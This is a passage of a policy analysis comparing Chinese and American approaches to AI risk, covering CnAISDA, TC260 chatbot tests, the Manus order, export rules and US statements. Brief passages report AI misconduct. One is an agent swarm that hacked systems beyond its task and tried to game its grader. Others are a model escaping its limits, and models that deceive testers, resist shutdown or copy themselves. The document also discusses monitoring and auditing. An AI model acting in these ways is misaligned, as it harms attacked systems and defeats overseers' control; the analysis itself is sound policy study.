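The scientists who fear catastrophe have had more success than most in turning their concern into an organisation, CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, trace it to the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China joined other governments in recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced the first government institutes for AI safety there.

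Some Chinese experts soon wanted an institute too, and several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024. A month later the Third Plenum called for oversight systems for AI safety, and an official from Jiangsu province wrote in the People's Daily that these should include research on "frontier safety technology". Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that already claimed the title. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event at the AI summit in Paris.

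CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, coordinates industry associations and does work for the military industry. It has little connection with AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to speak for development. The best-known people behind CnAISDA are Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

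As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not. It also showed few signs of taking on a role in regulating Chinese companies. Fu Ying says that CnAISDA has government support, but it is unclear from which part. Its website was only in English, which suggests that its main audience is abroad.

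A network suited Beijing because the government did not have to choose between rival institutions and cities, and could send respected scientists to international meetings without imposing new tests on companies it wanted to grow. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. But CnAISDA made catastrophic risks a central concern, while France and India did not mention the danger of losing control of AI when they announced their institutes.

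The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is stricter in English than in Chinese. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) about them. Setting a threshold requires someone to decide what level of danger is too high, but officials can issue a warning without deciding that.

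Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are sincerely worried and that the government supported them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. That combination would explain why CnAISDA has famous members but no power over companies.

### What companies and laboratories have promised

In May 2024, AI companies from several countries made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in Paris the following February. Each signatory promised to write a safety framework with risk thresholds and to take protective measures if a model reached them. Companies choose their own thresholds, however, and could set them so high that they never have to act.

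China also has its own commitments, which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, released them. The ministry's involvement makes it awkward for a company to ignore its pledge openly. But the pledge is not a regulation, so breaking it, for example by training a dangerous model, would not in itself be illegal. Singer and colleagues leave open whether the alliance can bring the Chinese commitments into line with international ones.

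Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which a model's capabilities and safety should improve at the same rate. The name refers to the 45-degree line that progress would follow on a graph of one against the other. The graph makes the problem with current research easy to understand, but a company applying the rule would need a way to measure safety and capability on comparable scales, and somebody with the authority to stop development when safety fell behind.

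The paper that introduces the rule also arranges safety techniques in three layers. In the first, developers train a model to behave roughly as they want. In the second, they can intervene to correct it, and in the third, the model reflects on its actions and its understanding of human values. The third layer depends on the model being honest with itself and its developers, which is the hardest thing to check. Logogram concludes that the paper identifies useful areas of research but gives no detailed plan.

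Zhou's laboratory does research in line with its statements, including some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. The tests at CnAISDA's member institutions cover both kinds of official concern. Some check for content that officials consider harmful to China's national image, and others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

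### From experts' phrases to official texts

The scientists who speak out about extinction are not a representative sample of Chinese researchers. Foreign analysts look for people who talk about AI risk, so the people they find are concerned about it. Many of these scientists also have close ties abroad. Yao spent thirty years at American universities, Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade, and Xue runs a master's programme in which about 80 per cent of the students come from outside China. Logogram thinks some experts may talk about safety partly to join a global class of farsighted scientists. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the risks.

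Foreign ties don't make a concern insincere. Most of the statements that Logogram collected were in Chinese, often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, which would be a poor way to deceive foreigners. But Chinese intellectuals have the most freedom to speak on subjects where the leadership has not yet made up its mind, so their warnings may be a sign that the leaders are undecided rather than that they agree.

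Some of the experts' phrases did later appear in official texts, though not always with the same meaning.

| Phrase | Earlier use by experts | Later official use | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "always under human control" | Ethical norms from a science ministry committee that Xue chaired, 2021 | Xi in Shanghai, July 2026; TC260, September 2026 | Little |
| "Global public good" | A paper on AI *safety*, with Xue as lead drafter, July 2024 | Xi from 2025 and Chen Yixin in 2026, about AI itself | Large |
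| "Early warning" | CnAISDA, February 2025, about systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Xi, April 2025, about AI risks in general | Broader |
| "Catastrophic risks" | CnAISDA, February 2025 | TC260, September 2026 | Little, but TC260 gives no example |

"Always under human control" is the strongest evidence that experts influenced Xi, because an expert committee used the wording before he did and with largely the same meaning. But Xi used it five years after the committee, and diplomats had long used similar language about weapons, so his drafters could have found it elsewhere. "Early warning" is much weaker evidence. Xi used it two months after the Paris event, but Chinese emergency planners were already using the term.

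Scientists' ideas can lose their original purpose by the time leaders adopt them, as the phrase "global public good" shows. If AI safety is a public good, countries should share research that prevents accidents, even with their rivals. But if the public good is AI itself, they should share the technology, which China wants from the United States and offers to poorer countries. When Xi uses the scientists' phrase in a speech, they may have gained his attention without persuading him of their argument.

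Experts also draw on leaders' statements. Xue had already warned abroad about loss of control. Xi's speech in Shanghai made it safer for Xue and his co-author to repeat that warning at home, and their People's Daily essay a month later quoted the speech.

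## What the state does with rules, firms and technology

Officials can easily adopt an approved phrase, but rules cost companies money and can drive away foreign investors. It is therefore useful to check what officials say against what the state requires, forbids and tolerates. The state's most detailed rules are for chatbots, and the CAC has applied them since 2023. In 2025 and 2026 the state also began to restrict where AI researchers, companies and technology could go. Meanwhile it pressed every industry to adopt AI and let companies give away some of the most capable models in the world.

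### How a chatbot reaches the public

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which no developer could have done. According to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), scholars published suggestions for softening the draft while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July 2023, adopted many of the suggestions. It covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without going through the procedure.

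TC260 set numerical requirements for the regulation's general duties in a 2024 technical standard. A company needs a filtering list of at least 10,000 keywords, and its model has to pass four main tests.

| What the company tests | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items, which people check | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
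| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou is building a chatbot. The start-up must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then put 1,000 questions to the finished chatbot and judge 930 of the answers acceptable. It refuses 288 of the 300 requests it should refuse, such as one for a leaflet against the socialist system. It also refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, which include some about China's political system, history and culture. The chatbot passes all three tests. The third prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China at all.

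The start-up then sends its results, keywords and test questions to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests on the model and passes the case on to Beijing. Singer and Sheehan report that specialist CAC teams have audited companies, mainly to check how often their models respond appropriately to politically sensitive questions. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, so the procedure has not kept many products off the market.

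The state also tolerates mistakes. The Hangzhou chatbot gave 70 bad answers, and the limit was 100. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may accept this because a chatbot's answer reaches only one user, so a slip about Tiananmen threatens the Party's control of opinion much less than a viral post does.

None of these tests would reveal a chatbot that was deceiving its developers, because they judge single answers and not how a model behaves during a long task. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an initial draft of the standard did mention "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. TC260 later began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, but the first draft of that standard did not mention these risks.

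Officials may have thought these risks too remote, or too hard for an inspector to test. Companies had a strong incentive to work on their models' answers to political questions, but this standard gave them little incentive to work on deception by the models.

Some Chinese tests bear on loss of control, but they are voluntary for companies. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, runs a platform called Fangsheng that apparently checks a model's answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products. A good score would be weak evidence of safety, since a model that never asks for rights could still resist being switched off.

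### The Manus order

The state's control over AI companies extends to who may own them. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing start-up, launched an AI agent called Manus in March 2025, and state media hailed it as a symbol of national innovation. Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026), an AFP chronology, reports that the company laid off dozens of staff in China a few months later and moved its core team to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion.

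China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would look into Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China during the review. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. The one-line order did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). It relied on rules in force since 2021 that let the state review foreign investment for threats to national security. The law firm O’Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which suggests that registering a business abroad will not put it out of Beijing's reach.

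Manus announced its separation from Meta on 11 August. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* reports that Manus told some users it had to delete data they had created since the purchase. By early September the founders were running the company again, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its ownership as unresolved, with talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

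The NDRC gave no reason for its order, so its motive has to be inferred. Max Liu, an industry analyst, told AFP that Beijing thought the sale of a Chinese start-up's talent and technology to an American giant would set a bad precedent. This is the most natural explanation, because the order changed only the owner, and an agent that might escape its users' control would be as dangerous under Chinese owners as under Meta. The case is strong evidence that Beijing is concerned about who holds the technology, but it doesn't show either way whether Beijing is concerned about runaway AI.

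American policy also contributed to the company's troubles. A source told AFP that Butterfly Effect had planned to move only a small team to Singapore. It moved everyone after American officials began investigating its American investor, Benchmark Capital, under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI.

### Passports and chips

Restrictions on people started with DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan report that in 2025 provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things the state could classify as secret.

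The restrictions have since spread. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, says that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad since earlier in the year. The requirement now extends to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. These details come from unnamed people who did not know whether the requirement applied to every family, and the industry ministry did not reply to questions. Beijing has long placed the same restrictions on nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies.

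The state has also published rules on exit bans, which took effect on 15 September. The rules let officials stop people who endanger China's industrial or technological security from leaving the country, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Because these rules are public, the evidence for them doesn't depend on anonymous sources, as it does for the travel approvals.

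Such limits may keep trade secrets in China, but they also make it harder for researchers to discuss dangerous model behaviour with foreign colleagues. In this case, stricter Party control could make loss of control over AI a little more likely.

Pressure to use domestic chips comes from a different worry, that Washington can cut off supplies. The same worry is behind the state security minister's complaint about technology controls. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that officials had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A year later Chinese developers were still short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese models had used about 2×10²⁵ operations (single calculations) in training.

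### The export rules of October 2026

In July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese ones. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

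According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposed bans include AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law.

Companies would need a licence for the most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, a model would need one if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, but four have passed the parameter threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Safety is one of the top-ten measures, so a developer could need a licence because its model was unusually safe. That makes sense if officials see advanced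 models as national assets, but not if they are trying to contain dangerous ones.

IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and completed open-source release and overseas licensing") reprints the ministry's answers to reporters about the plan. The spokesperson spoke of always keeping AI under human control and of working with other countries on the risks of its spread and of *shikong* (loss of control). The ministry was using Xi's words, from his speech in Shanghai three months earlier, to justify a trade rule.

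Under the draft, a Chinese company with a model of three trillion parameters would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's computers. It would get a licence automatically to use its own cloud service abroad or to publish the model's weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. It would not need a licence to let foreigners use the model over the internet. The rules do not cover technology that is already public.

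The approval rules are almost the opposite of what someone mainly worried about runaway AI would have written. Publishing a model's weights is among the easiest routes to approval, even though a company can't recall them afterwards. The ministry's statements about human control fit the ban on attack tools better than they fit the licences for advanced models.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. According to a social-media account of the state broadcaster, cited by IT之家, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then released models openly. Registration did not stop them, but it can give officials notice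 before an open release, which nobody can undo. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) gives a similar reading of the plan, saying that Beijing is not closing off open models but has made clear that it could.

### Why a controlling state spreads AI so widely

The AI Plus programme (人工智能+) aims to put AI into every part of the economy. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme" because it rallied officials and companies but gave no ministry instructions. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local governments had already set their own goals. Liaoning's government, in the industrial north-east, aimed for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Doctors were using DeepSeek's models to help plan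 treatment, and officials were using them to search for missing people.

AI Plus is fairly easy to explain on the Party-control reading. Much of the adoption is in local governments and state-owned companies, the models come mostly from Chinese firms that the CAC supervises, and economic growth helps the Party stay in power. The policy is harder to explain if officials fear AI escaping human control, because agents in hospitals, factories and government offices create many more places where a system could do harm before anyone noticed. The leaders may believe that today's systems are safe enough, but that would mean they don't see loss of control as an urgent problem.

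The state's tolerance of open-weight models is harder to explain as Party control. Anyone in China with a powerful enough computer can download a model, retrain it to discuss Tiananmen, and use it without the CAC knowing. The state may accept this because few people will take the trouble, and because anyone who offers the retrained model to the public still has to register it. China also gains much more abroad than it loses in control at home. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's largest model, which had some government funding, was built on one of DeepSeek's, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation, which could help China spread its models further.

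Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government already has the power to limit open releases. That it hasn't used that power, he says, suggests officials aren't worried enough about the security risks to block them. This is a good argument, though officials could be quite worried and still think the advantages are greater. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing insists on both development and security, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

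By November 2026 the balance seemed to be shifting. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to attack computer networks. Alibaba had unveiled the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without publishing the weights. The month before, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

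The timing suggests that companies were responding to the proposed export rules, but they had other reasons too. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm in cyberattacks and later in biology. The changes address only one of the two technical dangers. Weakening a model's hacking skills makes it less useful to criminals and less able to break out of a test environment, but no less likely to resist correction.

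### Does Beijing tighten when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan have a theory that covers both the restrictions and the tolerance. They argue that Chinese leaders relax the rules and use AI to promote growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and reassert control when they feel strong.

The theory fits the early years well. From 2017 to early 2020 the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little. Chinese companies then came to dominate the market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. During this confident period officials stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote China's first rules for algorithms. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 showed that China had fallen behind, and by then growth had dropped to 3.1 per cent. The softer chatbot rules followed within months.

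DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leaders' confidence in January 2025, and officials soon began to look more closely at the company's staff and investors. They also adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content. The Manus order, the wider travel limits and the draft export rules followed in 2026, when Chinese models were closer to the frontier than before. Control has therefore risen and fallen roughly as Singer and Sheehan would expect.

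The kind of control has changed, though. They describe a state that responds to strength with "heavy-handed ideological measures", but the main new restrictions of 2026 were meant to stop people and technology from leaving the country. The government did not resume its crackdown on technology companies at home, and Xi was still encouraging open source in July. Much of this has a simpler explanation, which is that a government has little reason to restrict exports of technology that nobody abroad wants.

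It is also hard to know how strong China's leaders feel. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* collected very different estimates of China's position in June 2026. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the U.S. lead at six to nine months, while others thought the gap had nearly closed or that China lacked the chips to compete. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worried American companies. Explaining Beijing's restrictions by its confidence is circular if analysts infer that confidence from the restrictions.

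Singer and Sheehan also acknowledge that the theory no longer gives a clear forecast. Technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, but since then confidence has been high while the economy has been weak. The theory cannot distinguish between the two fears about control either. A more capable model is both more valuable to rivals and more dangerous if it escapes its operators, so officials with either fear would tighten the rules as Chinese models improved.

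### Accidents and hidden bad news

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that political control makes a serious AI accident more likely. Officials who report failures risk their careers, and censors stop the public from hearing about them. The leaders then learn about a danger only after it has grown.

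AI Plus strengthens this argument. A hospital director who has won praise for installing an AI agent has reason to blame a nurse when the agent recommends the wrong dose. If the nurse took the blame, other hospitals would keep using the same model and the regulator would have no record of the fault. The number of possible accidents is also growing. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China and says that the industry has put significantly more resources into agents. She expects more worrying incidents from China sooner or later.

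So far there is little direct evidence that anyone has covered up a serious AI accident in China, though a successful cover-up would leave none. Some Chinese developers discuss the problem openly. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". But the best-known case of a Chinese model getting past its limits, that of Kimi K3, became public through tests in Britain and the United States. Open weights let outsiders test a model without its developer's consent.

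One could reply to Drexel and Kelley that the same political system can stop a dangerous product quickly. Officials halted Ant's listing at the last minute, and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars when the leadership turned against it. A government that can do this could also order every hospital to switch off a faulty agent, without waiting for a court or worrying much about the developer's losses.

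Officials can use this power only after they learn that something is wrong. Ant's listing and the tutoring companies were public knowledge, so nobody had to report them. But officials would learn about a hospital agent that made rare but deadly mistakes, or a laboratory model that had copied itself to another computer, only if a frightened subordinate told them.

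## How Chinese and American accounts of AI risk compare

Some researchers in the United States have described their fears about AI directly to the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left the developer Anthropic, said people building advanced AI seriously believed that it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. ETV Bharat reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Xi Jinping and Chen Yixin have said nothing similar. This difference might suggest that Americans fear losing control of AI while the Chinese fear for the Party.

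People who draw this conclusion have usually made the wrong comparison, between Chinese officials and Americans outside government. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, compares an intelligence minister with the head of a private company. A Reuters report carried by CNA contrasts the "debate" in the United States with the views of Chinese "policymakers". But few American policymakers talk like Hubinger, and the president has called such fears a scam.

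### Who is alarmed in the United States

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most detailed American case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its own successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but far short of the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger warn about.

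Amodei saw little point in the pause that some campaigners wanted in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

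*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. It still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The Trump administration shares Amodei's wish to stay ahead but not his wish to slow down. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), which opens with a statement by Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. At a summit in India in February 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes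 AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Adoption and exports, which the title lists alongside sovereignty, are also Chinese priorities.

In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on government reviews of frontier models because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed it in June, without a ceremony, and the reviews are voluntary. In September, when reporters and executives were discussing Amodei's essay, Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart president". He also wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and said there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

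Some legislators' views are closer to those of the researchers. An amendment proposed in June 2026 and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) lists "model autonomy" and "strategic deception" among the AI capabilities that matter most for national security, alongside nuclear, biological and cyber capabilities. But the list is meant to guide intelligence gathering, procurement and strategy in the competition over advanced AI. A legislator who sponsors such an amendment can take deceptive models seriously and still want America to have the most capable models.

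On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord's name could mislead readers of Zeng Yi's warnings about superintelligence, because Trump uses the term much more loosely. An American official who uses it may mean AI of any kind, including a chatbot. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump also ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition.

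### Speakers with similar jobs

The table compares three Chinese sources with their nearest American counterparts. It pairs TC260 with the companies that write their own safety rules, because the United States has no close equivalent.

| Speaker | What they fear | Who or what causes it | Who should act | What evidence would prompt action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Hostile uses of AI, and dependence on foreign technology | Enemies, foreign agencies and countries ahead in AI | The Party, then ministries working together | Signs picked up by a planned monitoring platform |
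| Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | Faster cyberattacks, strong rivals, and machines that act against Americans' interests | Foreign states, criminals and possibly the machines | "Humans", not further specified | Not stated |
| TC260, the standards committee | A long list, including models that deceive testers and resist shutdown | Models, developers, users, attackers and foreign governments | Companies, checked by third parties and regulators | A higher risk grade, or failed tests |
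| American developers | Self-improving AI, rogue agents, and cyber or biological attacks | Models, criminals and careless competitors | Companies and outside evaluators; for Amodei, also legislators | A model that reaches a danger threshold, or a bad audit |
| Xi Jinping | AI beyond human control, abuse of AI, and overuse of "national security" | The technology, its users and some unnamed countries | Governments, working together | Early warnings of an unspecified kind |
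| Donald Trump | A Chinese victory, and rules that make one likelier | China and his critics at home | A strong president, and companies that police themselves | Not stated |

### Two intelligence chiefs

Gabbard, the American intelligence chief, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate in March 2026. Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, covers threats from fentanyl to missiles and gives AI only about three paragraphs. In them, she said that humans must remain in control of machines that may "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The article by Chen, China's security minister, was entirely about AI but did not mention machines acting on their own. On this one point, Gabbard was closer than Chen to Xi's speech in Shanghai.

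Gabbard's sentence could refer to weapons. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the corresponding part of the written assessment as a special warning about autonomy in warfare. She also said that armies had used AI in recent conflicts to choose targets and speed up decisions, which she took as a sign of danger. Chen, by contrast, concluded from the war with Iran that whoever has the better algorithms will win.

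Gabbard and Chen each focus on the other's country, but they use different evidence. Gabbard called China the most capable competitor in AI. Her example of AI in cybercrime was an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, health services and religious institutions. Defense One calls the campaign China-run, but the official text of Gabbard's statement attributes it only to "cyber actors". The attack was real, though she did not name the model used. Chen named two American models but did not allege that anyone had used them to attack China.

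The two lists differ most on propaganda, which Chen puts first and Gabbard does not mention. Older American assessments did cover the subject, so the contrast between a one-party state and a democracy does not seem to explain the difference. In 2024 the agencies expected governments to use generative AI for "transnational repression", and officials at the Senate hearing spoke about election interference and Russian influence operations in Ukraine. The 2025 assessment noted Russian deepfakes but did not explain their purpose, and in 2026 the agencies dropped the subject almost entirely. Defense One notes that the Republican Party and the Trump administration had by then dismantled much of the American effort against disinformation. Chen's vocabulary is also used outside China. In the week of Gabbard's testimony, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken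 "cognitive warfare to the next level".

American officials who list AI propaganda as a threat usually worry about elections and foreign wars, whereas Chen worries about rumours that could weaken the Party. The agencies' silence in 2026 is poor evidence that the threat has become less serious, because Gabbard, like Chen, presented the dangers that her leader wanted to hear about. She told the senators that her assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, and Chen began with Xi's instructions.

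Chen's ministry is also concerned about the power of American companies, a concern Gabbard could not easily raise in front of American senators. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026), who holds a senior post at the ministry's think tank, CICIR, writes that breakthroughs like Anthropic's Mythos model concentrate power in a few technology giants and may intensify geopolitical competition. Li worries about who owns such a model, and that worry would be just as strong if the model always obeyed its owner.

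### A standards committee and the companies

TC260 and Amodei published within two days of each other, and both wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that people might lose the ability to control the result. The Hugging Face attack disturbed Amodei, and TC260's examples very probably include it. TC260 could hardly have copied Amodei in two days, and Wang Lihong of the CAC had already warned about models escaping their sandboxes on 1 September, eleven days before Amodei's essay. The warning came at a press conference where, according to 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five main kinds of safety risk"), the regulator set out five kinds of AI risk.

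TC260 asks for "attention and vigilance" towards self-improving AI and offers practical rules for agents, while Amodei wants limits on how fast companies let AI improve itself. If both are right about the danger, TC260's response is too weak, because vigilance does not give anyone more time. But TC260 writes for companies that must follow the government's wishes, and the government wants more AI in every industry. Amodei runs a company close to the frontier and can propose slower development without anyone's permission.

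American developers and Chinese regulators also judge danger differently. The main American developers signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which rely on thresholds for what a model can do, even before its release. TC260's grades also depend on where and how widely people use the model. If an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, an American developer that followed its own rules would have to act at once. A Chinese regulator could give the same model a fairly low grade until somebody sold it to an electricity company. A mediocre agent that runs a thousand hospital pharmacies would get a high grade in China but probably would not reach any American threshold.

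The lower layers of checks on AI companies are similar in China and the United States, but regulators have the final say in China's three-layer system, while a committee of the company's own board has it in the four-layer White House accord. Under the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team then checks these controls, an independent auditor checks them again, and the board committee oversees all of this work. The signatories also agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard notes that they did not choose a common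 auditor or testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor.

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators goes further than either arrangement. Outsiders with the same access as ordinary employees would watch how a company trains its models as well as test the finished product. They would have a better chance of catching a model that behaves well only during tests, because they would also see it at other times. Amodei says the accord advocates "similar steps", but this overstates the similarity, because an auditor who visited only once a year would satisfy the accord's wording. China has not proposed such evaluators, according to Reuters, so on this point the head of an American company wants closer supervision of AI laboratories than the Chinese state has asked for.

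The Chinese rules are also more accessible than some American ones. TC260 published its framework in two languages, so outsiders could find out what Chinese regulators think a dangerous model does. They could not find out what American reviewers were looking for, because the framework for reviewing frontier models under Trump's June order had not been made public. On 9 September, ARI, an advocacy group, asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to such models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

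### Xi and Trump

Xi speaks more cautiously about AI in public than Trump does. In Shanghai he called for laws, monitoring and measures against loss of control, while Trump has compared such fears to a "global warming scam". Judged by these statements alone, China's government appears worried about runaway AI and America's does not.

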